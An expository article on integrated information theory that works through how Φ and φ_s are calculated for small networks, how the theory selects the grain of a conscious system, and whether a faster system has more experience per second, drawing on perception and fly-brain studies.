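# Clock Speed, Temporal Grain and the Amount of Experience per Unit Time in Integrated Information Theory

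## What integrated information measures, and why speed raises a question

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*. He and his colleagues have revised it several times since. They hold that a physical system is conscious when, as a whole, it has causal power over itself beyond the power its parts have separately. One of their measures of this power, Φ (capital phi), is meant to be the amount of consciousness a system has in its current state.

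Suppose two systems have the same causal organisation, meaning that they have the same parts and connections, and each part responds to the others with the same probabilities. One runs a thousand times faster, so it goes through ten thousand states while the other goes through ten. Does the fast system have more experience per second? And if both are in pain, does a second of the fast system's pain count for more?

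IIT assigns an amount of consciousness to one system in one state. It has no rule for adding these amounts over time, so neither question can be answered without such a rule.

### From experience to causal power

In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) start from experience rather than from facts about brains. They hold that experience exists and that five properties, the axioms, are true of every conceivable experience. Each axiom has a corresponding postulate about the physical substrate of the experience. Here, something exists physically if it can take and make a difference, meaning that other things can affect it and it can affect them.

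- Intrinsicality: an experience exists for whoever has it. Its substrate must therefore have causes and effects within itself.
- Information: an experience is this specific one. The substrate's current state must therefore pick out a specific cause state and a specific effect state.
- Integration: an experience is one whole (nobody has one experience of the left half of a room and a separate one of the right half). The substrate must pick out its cause and effect as a whole, in a way that does not reduce to its parts.
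- Exclusion: an experience is definite, and contains what it contains and no more. The substrate must be one definite set of units.
- Composition: an experience has structure, such as a hand, a book, and the hand's lying on the book. Subsets of the substrate must have causes and effects of their own, which can overlap.

The postulates do not follow deductively from the axioms. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, epiphenomenalists think that conscious states exist but cause nothing, so they can accept that experience exists while denying that existence requires causal power. Tononi defends the postulates as a good explanation of the axioms, which is a weaker claim than saying the axioms prove them.

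Time is not one of IIT's axioms. Albantakis and colleagues consider it, since an experience usually feels as though it flows from past to future, but reject it because an experience without that feeling is conceivable. Older statements of the exclusion axiom came closer to addressing speed, and the encyclopedia's summary of that axiom adds that consciousness "flows at a particular speed". The version in Tononi and Boly's *Integrated Information Theory* (2025) concerns only how much an experience contains. The corresponding postulate still involves time, because the units of a conscious system must have a definite grain in time as well as in space, and IIT has a search procedure for finding that grain.

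### A network of two units

In IIT, a unit is anything with exactly two states, such as on and off, that one can observe and manipulate. A system's state is the combined state of all its units, and an update is one step in which every unit takes its next state.

Take two units, A and B. At each update A copies the state B was in, and B copies the state A was in. Each copy comes out right three times in four. To describe the network completely, an experimenter would put it into each of its four states, many times over, and record what followed. The result is a transition probability matrix, a table of the probability of each next state given each present state:

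| Present state | Next: both off | Next: only A on | Next: only B on | Next: both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |
| Only A on | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
| Only B on | 0.1875 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| Both on | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.5625 |

For IIT this table is the whole physical description. What the units consist of makes no further difference.

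Suppose both units are on. The probability that both are on after the next update is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. Averaged over all four starting states, the probability of that outcome is only 0.25. The current state has raised it, and IIT measures the rise like this:

0.5625 × log₂(0.5625 / 0.25) ≈ 0.658

The logarithm measures how far the probability has risen above chance. The factor in front shrinks the result when the outcome is uncertain. The unit is the intrinsic bit, or ibit.

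Next comes integration: how much of this power would survive if the network fell into two pieces? To find out, one cuts connections and replaces the missing inputs with coin flips. With both connections cut, the probability of "both on" drops back to 0.25, and all 0.658 ibits are gone. With one connection cut, the loss is 0.329. IIT judges a system by its weakest link, the cut that does the least damage, but larger cuts naturally do more damage, so Albantakis and colleagues first divide each loss by the number of connections the cut could affect. Here the two cuts tie, and their tie-break takes the larger loss. (The calculation for causes gives the same number, since the network is symmetrical. Where the two sides differ, IIT takes the lower.)

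The result is the system integrated information, φ_s, which measures how far a system in its current state specifies its own cause and effect as a whole, beyond what its parts specify. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (Tanabe, 2026) derives the same 0.658 ibits for this network from a general formula for rings of noisy copying units.

IIT uses φ_s to identify conscious systems. A set of units is a complex if its φ_s is higher than that of every other set that overlaps it, and according to IIT, a complex is the substrate of one experience. Unit A alone has a φ_s of zero because its next state depends on B and not on itself. The pair is therefore a complex, unless it is part of a larger set with a higher φ_s. A larger set can also have a lower φ_s than a smaller set within it. In a three-unit example from Albantakis and colleagues, one pair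 has a φ_s of 0.17, compared with 0.06 for one of its members and 0.13 for all three units. The third unit is not part of the pair's experience, even though it interacts with the pair.

Once the complex is known, one can calculate Φ, its structure integrated information, from what each subset of its units does within it. A's being on raises the probability that B will be on from 0.5 to 0.75, which gives 0.75 × log₂(0.75 / 0.5) ≈ 0.439 ibits. A's most likely cause, B's having been on, has the same value. This cause and effect together form a "distinction", and B has one too. The pair acting jointly adds none, because its effect splits fully into A's effect on B and B's effect on A. Distinctions whose causes or effects overlap also form "relations", and a single distinction can form one with itself. A's does, because its cause and effect both involve B in the same state. This adds another 0.439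 ibits, and B's distinction adds the same amount in the same way. Φ is the sum over all distinctions and relations, so by the 2023 definitions this network has a Φ of about 1.75 ibits.

The two quantities called "phi" are easy to confuse. According to Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) in *Integrated information theory*, φ_s identifies where in a system consciousness arises, and Φ gives its overall amount. A system could have a higher φ_s than every candidate system that overlaps it and still have very little Φ.

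No length of time appears in this arithmetic. The table would be the same for relays that update once a second and transistors that update a thousand times a second. If the search for the right grain selects the same update in both networks, both have a φ_s of 0.658 and a Φ of 1.75 when their units are on. These values are amounts in ibits, not rates in ibits per second.

IIT's proponents intend this. They use "experience" only for a single moment, which Grasso, Juel and colleagues (2024) call a "timeslice" in *Glossary of IIT Terms*. Tononi and Boly, whose slogan is "being is not happening", hold that conscious entities exist as structures here and now rather than as processes.

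Φ can be compared to a temperature reading, which is not an amount per unit of time. Heating engineers do add temperatures up over time, into degree-days, because the total tracks how much fuel a building needs. Anyone who adds up Φ over a second or a lifetime also needs a reason for doing so.

### Three questions about speed

To conclude that a system running a thousand times faster feels a thousand times as much pain, one has to assume that each of its moments contains as much experience as a moment of the slower system, that it has a thousand times as many moments per second, and that every moment counts equally toward the total. Any one of these assumptions could be false even if the others are true.

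IIT measures the amount of experience in a moment by Φ, which can vary enormously between systems. Tononi and Boly give upper bounds for a complex of n units of 2ⁿ − 1 distinctions and 2^(2ⁿ − 1) − 1 relations. Two units allow at most three distinctions and seven relations, while five allow 31 distinctions and more than two billion relations. Most systems will fall well short of these bounds, but *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (2026) proves that systems meeting every postulate can have arbitrarily large amounts of integrated information. A thousandfold difference in speed could be trivial compared with the difference in Φ between a small system and a large one.

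Barrett and colleagues doubt that a higher Φ simply means more consciousness. They point out that a single value of Φ describes a system at one moment, and suggest using several numbers to describe consciousness over a period. Mean Φ would measure intensity, and other measures would track how much the contents vary and how complex they are. A mean, unlike a sum, does not grow merely because there are more values.

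More updates per second need not mean more experiences, because the number of experiences depends on where one ends and the next begins. Barrett and colleagues discuss a large grid of logic gates, all inactive. On their reading of IIT, the grid has an experience when an engineer first assembles it and no further experiences while it stays inactive. One could equally count a new, identical experience at every update. The formulas for φ_s and Φ take one state as input, so they don't determine which count is right. Running the idle grid a thousand times faster would add no experiences on the first count, but would multiply their number by a thousand on the second.

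How to weigh moments in a sum of welfare is an ethical question that IIT leaves open. Someone who fully accepts IIT could think that each painful experience matters equally, however short it is, or that each second of pain does, however many experiences make it up. Φ doesn't provide the weights, because it measures how much consciousness there is, and a large amount of consciousness can be pleasant, painful or neither. Barrett and colleagues find it hard to see how IIT could capture the capacity for suffering.

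### Where the theory stands

IIT grew out of a hypothesis about brain dynamics that Tononi and Gerald Edelman published in 1998. Versions 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 came out starting in 2004, and version 4.0 appeared in a journal in 2023. According to *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (2026), the versions differ mainly in how they measure the difference between the whole system and the cut one, and in how they choose the cut.

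The definitions are still changing. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, add the requirement that a system must not only make one state more probable but also keep a repertoire of alternative states available to itself. Tanabe states the revised φ_s, which can no longer exceed the surprise value of the selected state, −log₂ of its probability. For the two-unit network this limit is 0.830 ibits, so its φ_s of 0.658 is unchanged. If the units instead copy each other perfectly, φ_s is 2 ibits under the 2023 definition, the most that two such units can reach, but zero under the revised one, because a certain outcome has no surprise value. Under the revised definition that network is therefore not conscious as a whole, so it is important to check which version was used to calculate a given value.

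Researchers also dispute whether IIT is correct. The best-known evidence in its favour comes from experiments that stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure the complexity of the brain's response, which is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakeful rest, as IIT predicts. Barrett and colleagues accept this result but note that weaker versions of IIT fit it equally well, and arguably so do rival theories. In *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, Highfield (2026) reports on a paper in *Neuron* in which Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen conclude that grand theories of consciousness, including IIT, have not proved their worth.

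A more basic obstacle to comparing real systems at different speeds is that nobody has computed Φ for a real physical system, and Barrett and colleagues argue that it is not even well defined for one. The formulas require the probability of the next state given the present state alone, but at the grains neuroscientists typically use to model a brain, its next state also depends on earlier ones. IIT requires a comparison of all possible grains, so a single grain with this dependence is enough to leave the calculation without a definite result.

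## How IIT selects the grain of a conscious system

The grain of the two copying units was fixed in advance at two units and one update at a time, but a brain has no grain given in advance. A researcher could describe the same piece of cortex as molecules, synapses, neurons or groups of neurons, and could follow its state from one millisecond to the next or from one second to the next. Each description has its own transition probability matrix, and therefore its own φ_s. According to IIT, at most one of them describes a conscious system, and nothing has an experience at the other grains, though descriptions at those grains may be indispensable to neuroscientists.

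### Why there must be one grain

*Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (2024) applies the exclusion postulate to grain as well as borders, so the units and the updates over which they change must each have a definite size.

*Only what exists can cause* (2022), a defence of free will based on IIT, uses a principle of "no free existence", under which a unit can contribute its causal power to only one conscious entity. This rules out consciousness at two grains in the same tissue. If neurons followed over one millisecond and groups of neurons followed over thirty both counted as conscious systems, the tissue would have two experiences at once, with different contents, and each neuron would contribute its causal power to both.

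That argument establishes that there is a single grain, but not which one. IIT selects it using the principle of maximal existence, which holds that among candidates competing for the same units, the one that exists is the one that exists most. Since φ_s measures how much something exists as one thing, IIT selects the grain with the highest φ_s. Albantakis and colleagues allow anything to be a candidate, from whole brain regions down to atoms and quarks.

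The principle is an extra assumption, since other rules, such as always choosing the finest grain, would also pick out a single grain. IIT's proponents reply that there has to be a sufficient reason why a conscious system has these units and not others, and that degree of existence is such a reason. Someone who doesn't already think of φ_s as a degree of existence will find this less compelling.

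A coarser grain can have a higher φ_s than the finest grain, even though a complete description of the smallest parts leaves nothing out. This is because φ_s is higher when a system's present state makes one particular past and future state much more probable, and a group of unreliable parts can be far more reliable than its members.

### What a macro unit consists of

Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic units*, set out the current procedure for comparing grains. They start from micro units, the finest units that anyone can observe and manipulate, and from micro updates, the single steps in which those units change. A macro unit combines several micro units, several micro updates, or both. Four things define it:

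- its micro constituents, meaning the micro units that make it up;
- its update grain τ, the number of micro updates over which its state is defined;
- a mapping, which assigns "on" or "off" to every sequence of states that the constituents could go through in τ updates;
- its share of the background, meaning the units outside the system that may carry its influence.

Many mappings are possible. Two constituents have four joint states, so over one update there are 16 ways to label those states on or off. Two of these give every state the same label and are useless, which leaves 14. Over two updates, the same pair can go through 16 sequences of states, which allows 65,534 usable mappings. For four constituents over two updates, the number is about 10⁷⁷.

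IIT limits macro units to two states because a unit with more would need internal mechanisms to distinguish them. Those mechanisms would add causal power that belongs to the micro level, and the integration test would miss it because cuts between macro units could not affect it.

The background matters only when τ is greater than one. In a single update, a unit outside the system is only a background condition. Over several updates, a macro unit can affect a background unit, which then affects another macro unit. If the same background unit could relay influence for two macro units, its causal power would be counted twice. Marshall and colleagues therefore assign each background unit to at most one macro unit, choosing the assignment that gives the system the highest φ_s.

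Macro units can also be built in stages. For example, if each update of a "meso" unit covers four micro updates, a macro unit defined over two meso updates has a τ of eight. Units of different grains can belong to the same system. For counting experiences, it matters that a macro unit's state is always read backwards from the present micro update, so it can change at every micro update rather than only once every τ updates.

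When a system built in this way has more integrated information than the candidates it is compared with, its units are its intrinsic units. These are the units it has from its own perspective, and according to IIT, they account for what its experience is like.

### No units out of nothing

With 10⁷⁷ mappings to choose from, an experimenter could put two unrelated parts under one label just because doing so gave a good score. Marshall and colleagues prevent this by requiring a unit to be "maximally irreducible within". Its constituents, taken as a system, must have a φ_s that is above zero and higher than that of any other admissible system made from the same constituents and background, using updates no longer than the unit's own.

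Four micro units in a square, all off, illustrate the rule. Each unit turns on with a probability of 0.05 when all its inputs are off. This probability rises by 0.05 if the unit itself is already on, and by 0.6 if its horizontal neighbour is on. Vertical neighbours are not connected. A single unit has a φ_s of 0.024, but a vertical pair has a φ_s of zero, so the pair cannot serve as a unit.

Now add a faint vertical connection that raises the probability by 0.01. The pair's φ_s becomes 0.005. This is more than zero, so a rule that asked only for some integration would let it through. But it is still well below the 0.024 of either member alone, and the pair fails again. With a vertical connection of 0.25 the pair does better than its members and qualifies. (It may still lose the contest, but at least it can enter.)

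A complex must have a higher φ_s than every system that overlaps it, including larger ones, at every grain. A unit must have a higher φ_s only than the systems inside it, because IIT maximises the φ_s of the whole complex. If units also had to exceed larger systems, no unit could be part of a more integrated whole.

IIT requires checking all grains, but *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* compares each of its systems only with that system's own subsets at a single grain. Its proof therefore doesn't establish whether regrouping a system's units would give higher integrated information.

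### From micro probabilities to macro ones

Calculating φ_s for a candidate system requires a transition probability matrix for its macro units. Marshall and colleagues construct this matrix in four steps, because running the matrix for the micro units forward for τ updates and relabelling the results would double-count some influences.

1. **Remove borrowed influence.** Take each macro unit in turn as the one whose next state is to be found, say J₃. Leave the inputs to its own constituents alone. Replace all inputs to the constituents of the other macro units with noise, so that J₁ cannot get credit for affecting J₃ by way of parts of J₂. A background unit keeps only the inputs from the macro unit it belongs to and from that unit's other background units.
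2. **Extend to sequences.** Multiply the modified probabilities, update by update, to get the probability of every sequence of τ micro states from every starting state.
3. **Average out the background.** For effects, start the background in its actual present state. For causes, work out how probable each of its past states was, using Bayes' rule. The background can then change during the τ updates and pass influence along.
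4. **Translate into macro states.** Add up the probabilities of all the sequences that the mapping labels "on", and do the same for "off". To put a macro unit into a given state, run through every micro sequence with that label, giving each the same weight.

The result is an ordinary transition probability matrix. From there, φ_s is calculated the same way as for micro units, with no further reference to what the macro units consist of.

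The smallest example in *Intrinsic units* illustrates the last step. It has two micro units, A and B, both off. Each is a noisy AND gate that comes on with probability 0.05 if both are off or if only it is on, 0.06 if only its neighbour is on, and 0.95 if both are on. While both are off, turning one on would raise the other's probability of coming on only from 0.05 to 0.06. The pair's φ_s is only 0.005, and each unit alone has a φ_s of zero.

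We can treat the pair as one macro unit, α, which is on when both A and B are on. There is only one update and no background, so only the translation step affects the result. If α is on, it stays on with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. If α is off, the pair could be in any of three states, in which the probability of both being on next is 0.0025, 0.003 or 0.003. α therefore turns on with the average of these probabilities, about 0.0028.

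A single unit has no parts to cut apart, so all of its causal power counts as integrated. For α the weaker side is the cause. If it was equally likely to have been on or off before, the probability that it was off, given that it is off now, is 0.9109. Having been off raises the probability of being off now to 0.9972, from an average of 0.5473. Hence

φ_s(α) = 0.9109 × log₂(0.9972 / 0.5473) ≈ 0.788,

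more than 150 times the value for the same two gates taken separately.

### Three circuits in which the coarser grain wins

Marshall and colleagues calculated φ_s for this pair and for two larger circuits. All the values use the 2023 definition.

| Circuit | Highest φ_s among micro systems | φ_s of the macro system | Grouping | Micro updates per macro update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two noisy AND gates | 0.005 | 0.788 | One macro unit of two | 1 |
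| Four units | 0.044 | 1.004 | Two macro units of two | 1 |
| Eight units | 0.135 | 1.118 | Two macro units of four | 2 |

The four-unit circuit is a case of coarse-graining, in which the macro state depends only on how many constituents are on. Its units A, B, C and D are all off. A comes on with probability 0.05, plus 0.01 if it is already on, plus 0.1 if B is on, plus 0.8 if C and D are both on. B responds to C and D in the same way, and C and D respond likewise to A and B. A therefore depends mainly on whether C and D are both on, and we can predict little about it from either one alone. At the micro grain, a single unit has a φ_s of 0.004, the pair A and B has 0.044, and all four together have 0.020. If we count each pair as on when both its members are on, the circuit becomes two fairly reliable units that copy each other.

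The eight-unit circuit is an example of black-boxing, in which the macro state follows one output unit and the other constituents stay hidden inside the box. The circuit has two mirror-image halves, and all eight units are on. In the left half, units A and B roughly copy G, the output of the right half, and C, the left half's output, comes on if A or B is on. A signal from G takes one update to reach A and B and another to reach C. Over a single update, the state of one output therefore gives almost no information about the other. Over two updates the halves copy each other, so the macro system has a τ of 2.

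The same circuit shows the difference between the test for units and the test for complexes. The left half has a φ_s of 0.030 at the micro grain, while a set of two units from each half (A, C, E and G) has 0.135. The left half still qualifies as a unit because none of its subsets has a higher φ_s.

In two of the three circuits, the macro system only groups units. In the eight-unit circuit it also lengthens the update, so the effect of the longer update can't be separated from that of the grouping. For the two larger circuits, Marshall and colleagues tried only one promising way of defining the macro units. This is enough to rule out the micro grain, but not to identify which grain IIT selects.

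### When a longer update loses

A longer update can also lower φ_s. Take one unit that keeps its present state with probability 0.95 and otherwise switches. After two updates it is in its original state if it stayed put twice or switched twice:

0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905.

The probability after n updates is ½(1 + 0.9ⁿ), which is about 0.67 after ten updates and about 0.50, or chance level, after fifty.

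For a unit like this, the 2023 definition gives φ_s = p × log₂(2p), where p is the probability of ending up in the original state. If we define the unit by its state at the end of each interval, φ_s is 0.880 over one update, 0.775 over two and 0.291 over ten. Marshall and colleagues conclude that a single micro unit's φ_s is never highest over an interval longer than one update. Each extra update adds noise, and a single unit can't gain integration to offset it.

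A larger system may gain something, as the eight-unit circuit shows, because some influences take more than one update to arrive. Whether these influences outweigh the added noise depends on the wiring.

Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2018), in *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, give an example in which lengthening the update first lowers Φ and then raises it. They used IIT 3.0, in which Φ measured the irreducibility of the whole system, as φ_s does now, but the numbers are not comparable with those from version 4.0. Their circuit has 55 NOR gates, which come on only when all their inputs are off, arranged in five groups of eleven. At the level of single gates and single updates, Φ is 0.453. Grouping the gates into 20 AND and OR units over two updates lowers Φ to 0.080. Grouping them over four updates into five units, each of which computes the majority of its three inputs, raises Φ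 to 2.333.

Most other groupings of the same gates have a Φ of zero because they mix units whose signals take different numbers of updates to arrive. At any one update length, some units therefore make no difference to the others. A search that stopped when Φ fell at τ = 2 would have missed the best grain in this circuit.

### What the 2026 framework corrected

In *Can the macro beat the micro?* (2016), Erik Hoel and colleagues compared integrated information at different grains in simple neuron-like systems. They found that it can peak at a macro grain when the parts are noisy or when many past states lead to the same present one. They already took the spatial and temporal grain at which it peaks to be the grain of consciousness.

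Their macro units were coarse-grainings, which suit collections of similar parts. But a neuron's synapses, cell body and the start of its axon have different jobs, and averaging them would obscure what each one does. The 2018 paper introduced black boxes for systems whose parts differ in this way.

One of its circuits shows how hiding elements inside boxes can raise Φ. It has three XOR gates, each of which comes on when exactly one of its two inputs is on, and six relays that carry the gates' signals and delay them by one update. Taken as nine micro elements, the circuit has a Φ of 0.25. Over one update, an XOR gate affects only relays, and the state of a single relay gives no information about the next state of the gate it feeds, because the other input could be on or off. When the relays are placed inside the boxes and the grain is two updates, only the three gates remain, and any two of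 them jointly fix the next state of the third. Φ rises to 1.875. There are still three causal mechanisms, each as strong as before, but they now overlap, so any cut damages all of them.

*Intrinsic units* identifies a flaw in the 2018 method, which applied the integration requirement to the system as a whole and not to each macro unit. To prevent units from being made out of unrelated parts, the method tested integration with cuts between micro elements, and those cuts often went through the macro units. But if a system exists, for itself, as a set of macro units, there is nothing inside a unit for such a cut to separate. The 2026 framework first tests each unit separately, with the "maximally irreducible within" rule, and then cuts the system only between units.

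The earlier method also limited black boxes to one output element, required every unit in a system to have the same update length, and held the background fixed throughout the calculation. The new method allows any mapping to two states, which makes coarse-graining and black-boxing special cases. It also lets update lengths vary within a system and lets the background change during the calculation.

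The two papers also differ on what a peak means. In 2018, Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi attributed intrinsic causal power to every local maximum, including all three in the 55-gate circuit. Marshall and colleagues now attribute it only to the absolute maximum. They call units at the other peaks "extrinsic". In their view, these levels are useful for studying the system, as proteins and synapses are for studying a brain, but the system does not have an experience at them.

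### How the revised measure changes the winners

The definition of φ_s, the quantity used to select the grain, has also changed. The revision by Mayner and colleagues caps φ_s at the surprise value of the selected state, so a system that is too predictable has a low φ_s. For a single unit, φ_s peaks at 0.427, when the unit keeps its state with probability 0.744. Under the 2023 definition, φ_s was highest for a perfectly reliable unit.

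Macro units often have a higher φ_s than their parts because they are more predictable, so the revision lowers their φ_s the most. The macro unit α, made of two AND gates, stays off with probability 0.9972. The surprise value of that outcome is 0.004, and φ_s falls from 0.788 to 0.004. The φ_s of the two gates at the micro grain remains 0.005, so IIT now selects the micro grain.

Mayner and colleagues recalculated this example for different amounts of noise, replacing the probability 0.05 with p and 0.95 with 1 − p. The macro unit has the higher φ_s only when p lies between 0.096 and 0.5. In *Intrinsic units* p is 0.05, so the revised measure reverses the result of that paper's smallest example. The two papers share two authors, Marshall and Tononi, and came out eleven days apart in April 2026.

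In the four-unit circuit, the macro units also seem to have a lower φ_s than the micro pair A and B. When all the circuit's units are off, each macro unit comes on with an average probability of about 0.0068, so both stay off with probability 0.986. This gives a surprise value of 0.020, which is an upper limit on φ_s. The micro pair's φ_s is 0.044, which the revision leaves unchanged. This comparison uses Marshall and colleagues' mapping, and a different mapping might still give the macro units a higher φ_s than the micro pair. Mayner and colleagues did not recalculate the eight-unit circuit, which has the longer update.

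The revision also changes the result for a single unit over longer updates. Under the 2023 definition, the φ_s of a unit that keeps its state with probability 0.95 only falls as the updates get longer. Under the revised definition, the unit is too predictable over a single update, and its φ_s is only 0.074. That value rises to 0.144 over two updates, peaks at 0.417 over seven, and falls to 0.291 by ten, where the two definitions agree. For a more reliable unit, with a probability of 0.995, φ_s would peak at about 70 updates.

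This undercuts the rule that a single micro unit never does best at a longer update, which assumed that extra noise can only do harm. It means that the preferred update length can depend on which 2020s version of φ_s one uses, even for a system with one part. Showing that the seven-update version is an intrinsic unit would still require repeating the "maximally irreducible within" test with the revised values.

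### The contest ignores seconds

IIT compares grains without using any length of time, because the update grain τ is a number of micro updates. Marshall and colleagues describe macro units as groupings "over units" and "over updates", rather than "over space" and "over time" as earlier papers did, because IIT does not require space and time to be fundamental. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* states that "Time is implicit in the TPM", the transition probability matrix.

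IIT therefore compares grains by φ_s per state, not φ_s per second. The 55-gate circuit shows how the choice of measure could change which grain is selected. Suppose that each micro update takes a millisecond. The single gates have a Φ of 0.453 and update a thousand times a second, which comes to 453 per second. The majority units have a Φ of 2.333 over four milliseconds, or about 583 per second, so they have the higher value on either measure. If they had needed six milliseconds to reach the same Φ, they would have had only about 389 per second. A comparison of rates would then have selected the gates, while IIT would still have selected the majority units.

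A rule based on rates would also select one definite grain, so exclusion alone doesn't rule it out. A proponent of IIT could object that such a rule would make the grain depend on an outside clock, when the substrate of an experience is supposed to be definite from the system's own perspective. Leaving rates out also fits the view that a conscious entity exists as a structure in its present state. Because IIT ignores rates, it selects a macro system that takes a thousand micro updates to define one state over a micro system with a slightly lower φ_s, even though the micro system passes through a thousand states in that time.

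To convert a winning τ into a duration, one must separately determine how long a micro update lasts in that system. A τ of 2 is two milliseconds if a micro update lasts one millisecond, and two hours if it lasts one hour. Marshall and colleagues suggest an update grain of around 30 milliseconds for the human brain, but they take this figure from experiments on perception, not from a calculation of φ_s.

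## The temporal grain of brains, and whether it can be computed

Marshall and colleagues offer the figure of 30 milliseconds for the case in which the brain's intrinsic units are minicolumns, narrow vertical groups of roughly a hundred neurons in the cortex. The figure matches two thresholds from perception research: how close together in time two stimuli must be for people to judge them simultaneous, and how fast a stimulus must change to look static. Marshall and colleagues do not work out the figure for single neurons or much larger groups.

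### Two figures for the human brain

Northoff and Zilio (2022), in *From Shorter to Longer Timescales*, write that IIT predicts longer experiences, lasting 100 to 300 milliseconds, the period of brain rhythms of roughly three to ten cycles per second.

This is narrower than what IIT's proponents have said. The 2016 overview of the theory that Northoff and Zilio draw on gives a range from a few tens of milliseconds to a few hundred, and their own paraphrase starts even lower, at about ten. The estimate of 30 milliseconds therefore fits the 2016 range but not the narrower version. The overview uses 100 milliseconds in a worked example, but only as an assumption. Northoff and Zilio also cite *Can the macro beat the micro?* for their figure, but that paper's calculations are for simple simulated systems, not a brain.

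Neither the 30-millisecond figure nor the 100-to-300-millisecond figure comes from a calculation of φ_s. Both are estimates of where φ_s should peak if IIT is right, based on how long a moment of human experience seems to last. A peak at ten microseconds or ten seconds would count against the theory. But the agreement between IIT and perception can't count as evidence for IIT until someone finds the peak independently of perception.

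IIT's proponents have outlined how to look for it. An experimenter would excite one neuron with light, record from others, and sort their responses into bins of 10 milliseconds and then of 100. If the responses differed from trial to trial in the short bins but were consistent in the long ones, the longer timescale would have more causal power. (Under the revised φ_s, which penalises too much predictability, the most consistent timescale would not automatically win.)

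The brain may also have no single temporal grain. In the 2026 framework, units with different update lengths can belong to one complex, and the 2016 overview allows the grain to vary with brain region, age and the task a person is doing.

Northoff and Zilio object instead that any single short grain leaves something out. In "the mouse in my office is broken" and "the mouse in my office is dead", the last word determines which kind of mouse the listener pictures, so the content of the experience depends on several seconds of speech. They propose adding longer timescales from their own theory, which holds that brain activity before a stimulus shapes how it is experienced. A defender of IIT could answer that the earlier words affect the later experience by changing the state of the brain, which doesn't require one experience to last as long as the sentence.

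### What perception experiments measure

Some psychologists think that conscious perception comes in discrete steps, which would seem to make its grain easy to measure. Herzog, Drissi-Daoudi and Doerig (2020), in *All in Good Time*, argue for steps of up to about 450 milliseconds. In the experiments behind this figure, people watch streams of lines spreading outward from the centre of a screen. If one line has a small sideways offset, people see the following lines as offset too, although they are straight. If a later line has the opposite offset, the two tend to cancel, and people can't report either one separately. Offsets blend only if they fall within the same step, so two that are close together in time stay separate if a new step begins between them.

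On Herzog and colleagues' account, the brain processes the lines continuously and unconsciously, and a conscious percept appears only when the window closes. It can therefore take 450 milliseconds to determine what a percept will contain. In IIT's terms, this process could happen outside the complex or take many updates inside it, so the length of the window doesn't establish the update grain.

Other researchers doubt that conscious perception happens in steps. Peter White (2018) reviewed the evidence in *Is conscious perception a series of discrete temporal frames?* He did not consider the idea refuted, but he found no frame duration that the evidence consistently supports. Rhythms in brain activity are not enough to show that perception is periodic. A brain that perceived in frames would also need a way to mark where each frame ends and somewhere to hold information until the next one begins.

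Marshall and colleagues cite this same review for their figure of 30 milliseconds. They use it for the thresholds and do not endorse frames, and their framework does not imply them, since a macro unit's state can change at any micro update. White's criticism is a stronger objection to Northoff and Zilio's picture of IIT, in which experiences follow one another like the frames of a film. Still, anyone who takes a duration from this literature is choosing among conflicting estimates.

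Comparisons between species usually rely on the flicker-fusion frequency, the rate at which a flickering light starts to look steady.

| Animal | Flicker-fusion frequency | Length of one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 57 Hz | 18 ms |
| Human | about 60 Hz | 17 ms |
| Pied flycatcher (a small songbird) | 146 Hz | 7 ms |
| Some other insects | 200–350 Hz | 3–5 ms |

The eye may limit the figures in the last column, so we can't treat them as update grains and conclude that a flycatcher's moments are less than half as long as a human's. If the eye can't follow a faster flicker, the animal won't see it, however short the update grain of its complex. Leung and Tsuchiya (2022), in *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*, note that the fruit-fly figure comes from electrical recordings of the eye's response to light, and that they know of no behavioural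 test that confirms it. In humans the threshold also changes with the size and brightness of the light, and with how much else the person has to attend to.

Conversely, a complex with a long update grain could register a fast flicker if faster cells outside the complex detected it and a unit inside the complex came on for flickering lights and stayed off for steady ones. Hearing works somewhat like this. People easily tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 1,100, but nobody concludes that human experience updates every millisecond. A high flicker-fusion frequency is good evidence that part of an animal's visual system is fast, but only weak evidence about the grain of its experience.

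### A search for the peak in fly brains

Leung and Tsuchiya tried to find the peak by computing Φ from brain recordings at many timescales. As far as they knew, nobody had applied IIT directly to neural data for this purpose before. They used IIT 3.0, in which Φ has the role φ_s has now.

They began with a simulated system whose timescale they had set themselves. It has two channels, X and Y, with voltages that follow

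X(t) = −0.1 · X(t − 10) + b · Y(t − 10) + noise,

and a matching equation for Y. The coefficient b is 0.9 if Y's voltage ten steps earlier was above 0.9, and zero otherwise, which imitates neurons that communicate in bursts. All influence within the system takes exactly ten steps to arrive.

Leung and Tsuchiya built a transition probability matrix by counting a channel as on when its voltage was above its median, and recording how often each state followed each other state. They varied the timescale τ in two ways. "Skipping" compares the present state with the state τ steps later and ignores everything in between. "Downsampling" averages the voltage over blocks of τ steps and compares each block with the next. Φ was highest at τ = 10 with both methods, although skipping also gave smaller peaks around 60 and 360 steps.

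The real data came from 13 fruit flies, recorded first awake and then under anaesthesia. Each of the 15 recording channels across a fly's brain picked up the summed electrical activity of many nearby cells. Because Φ takes so long to compute, Leung and Tsuchiya treated every pair of channels as a separate system.

This time Φ tended to fall as τ grew when skipping was used, and to rise when downsampling was used. The best timescale was therefore the shortest or the longest, depending on the method, with no peak in between. Anaesthesia lowered Φ overall, as IIT predicts, but the trends with τ were the same as in waking flies.

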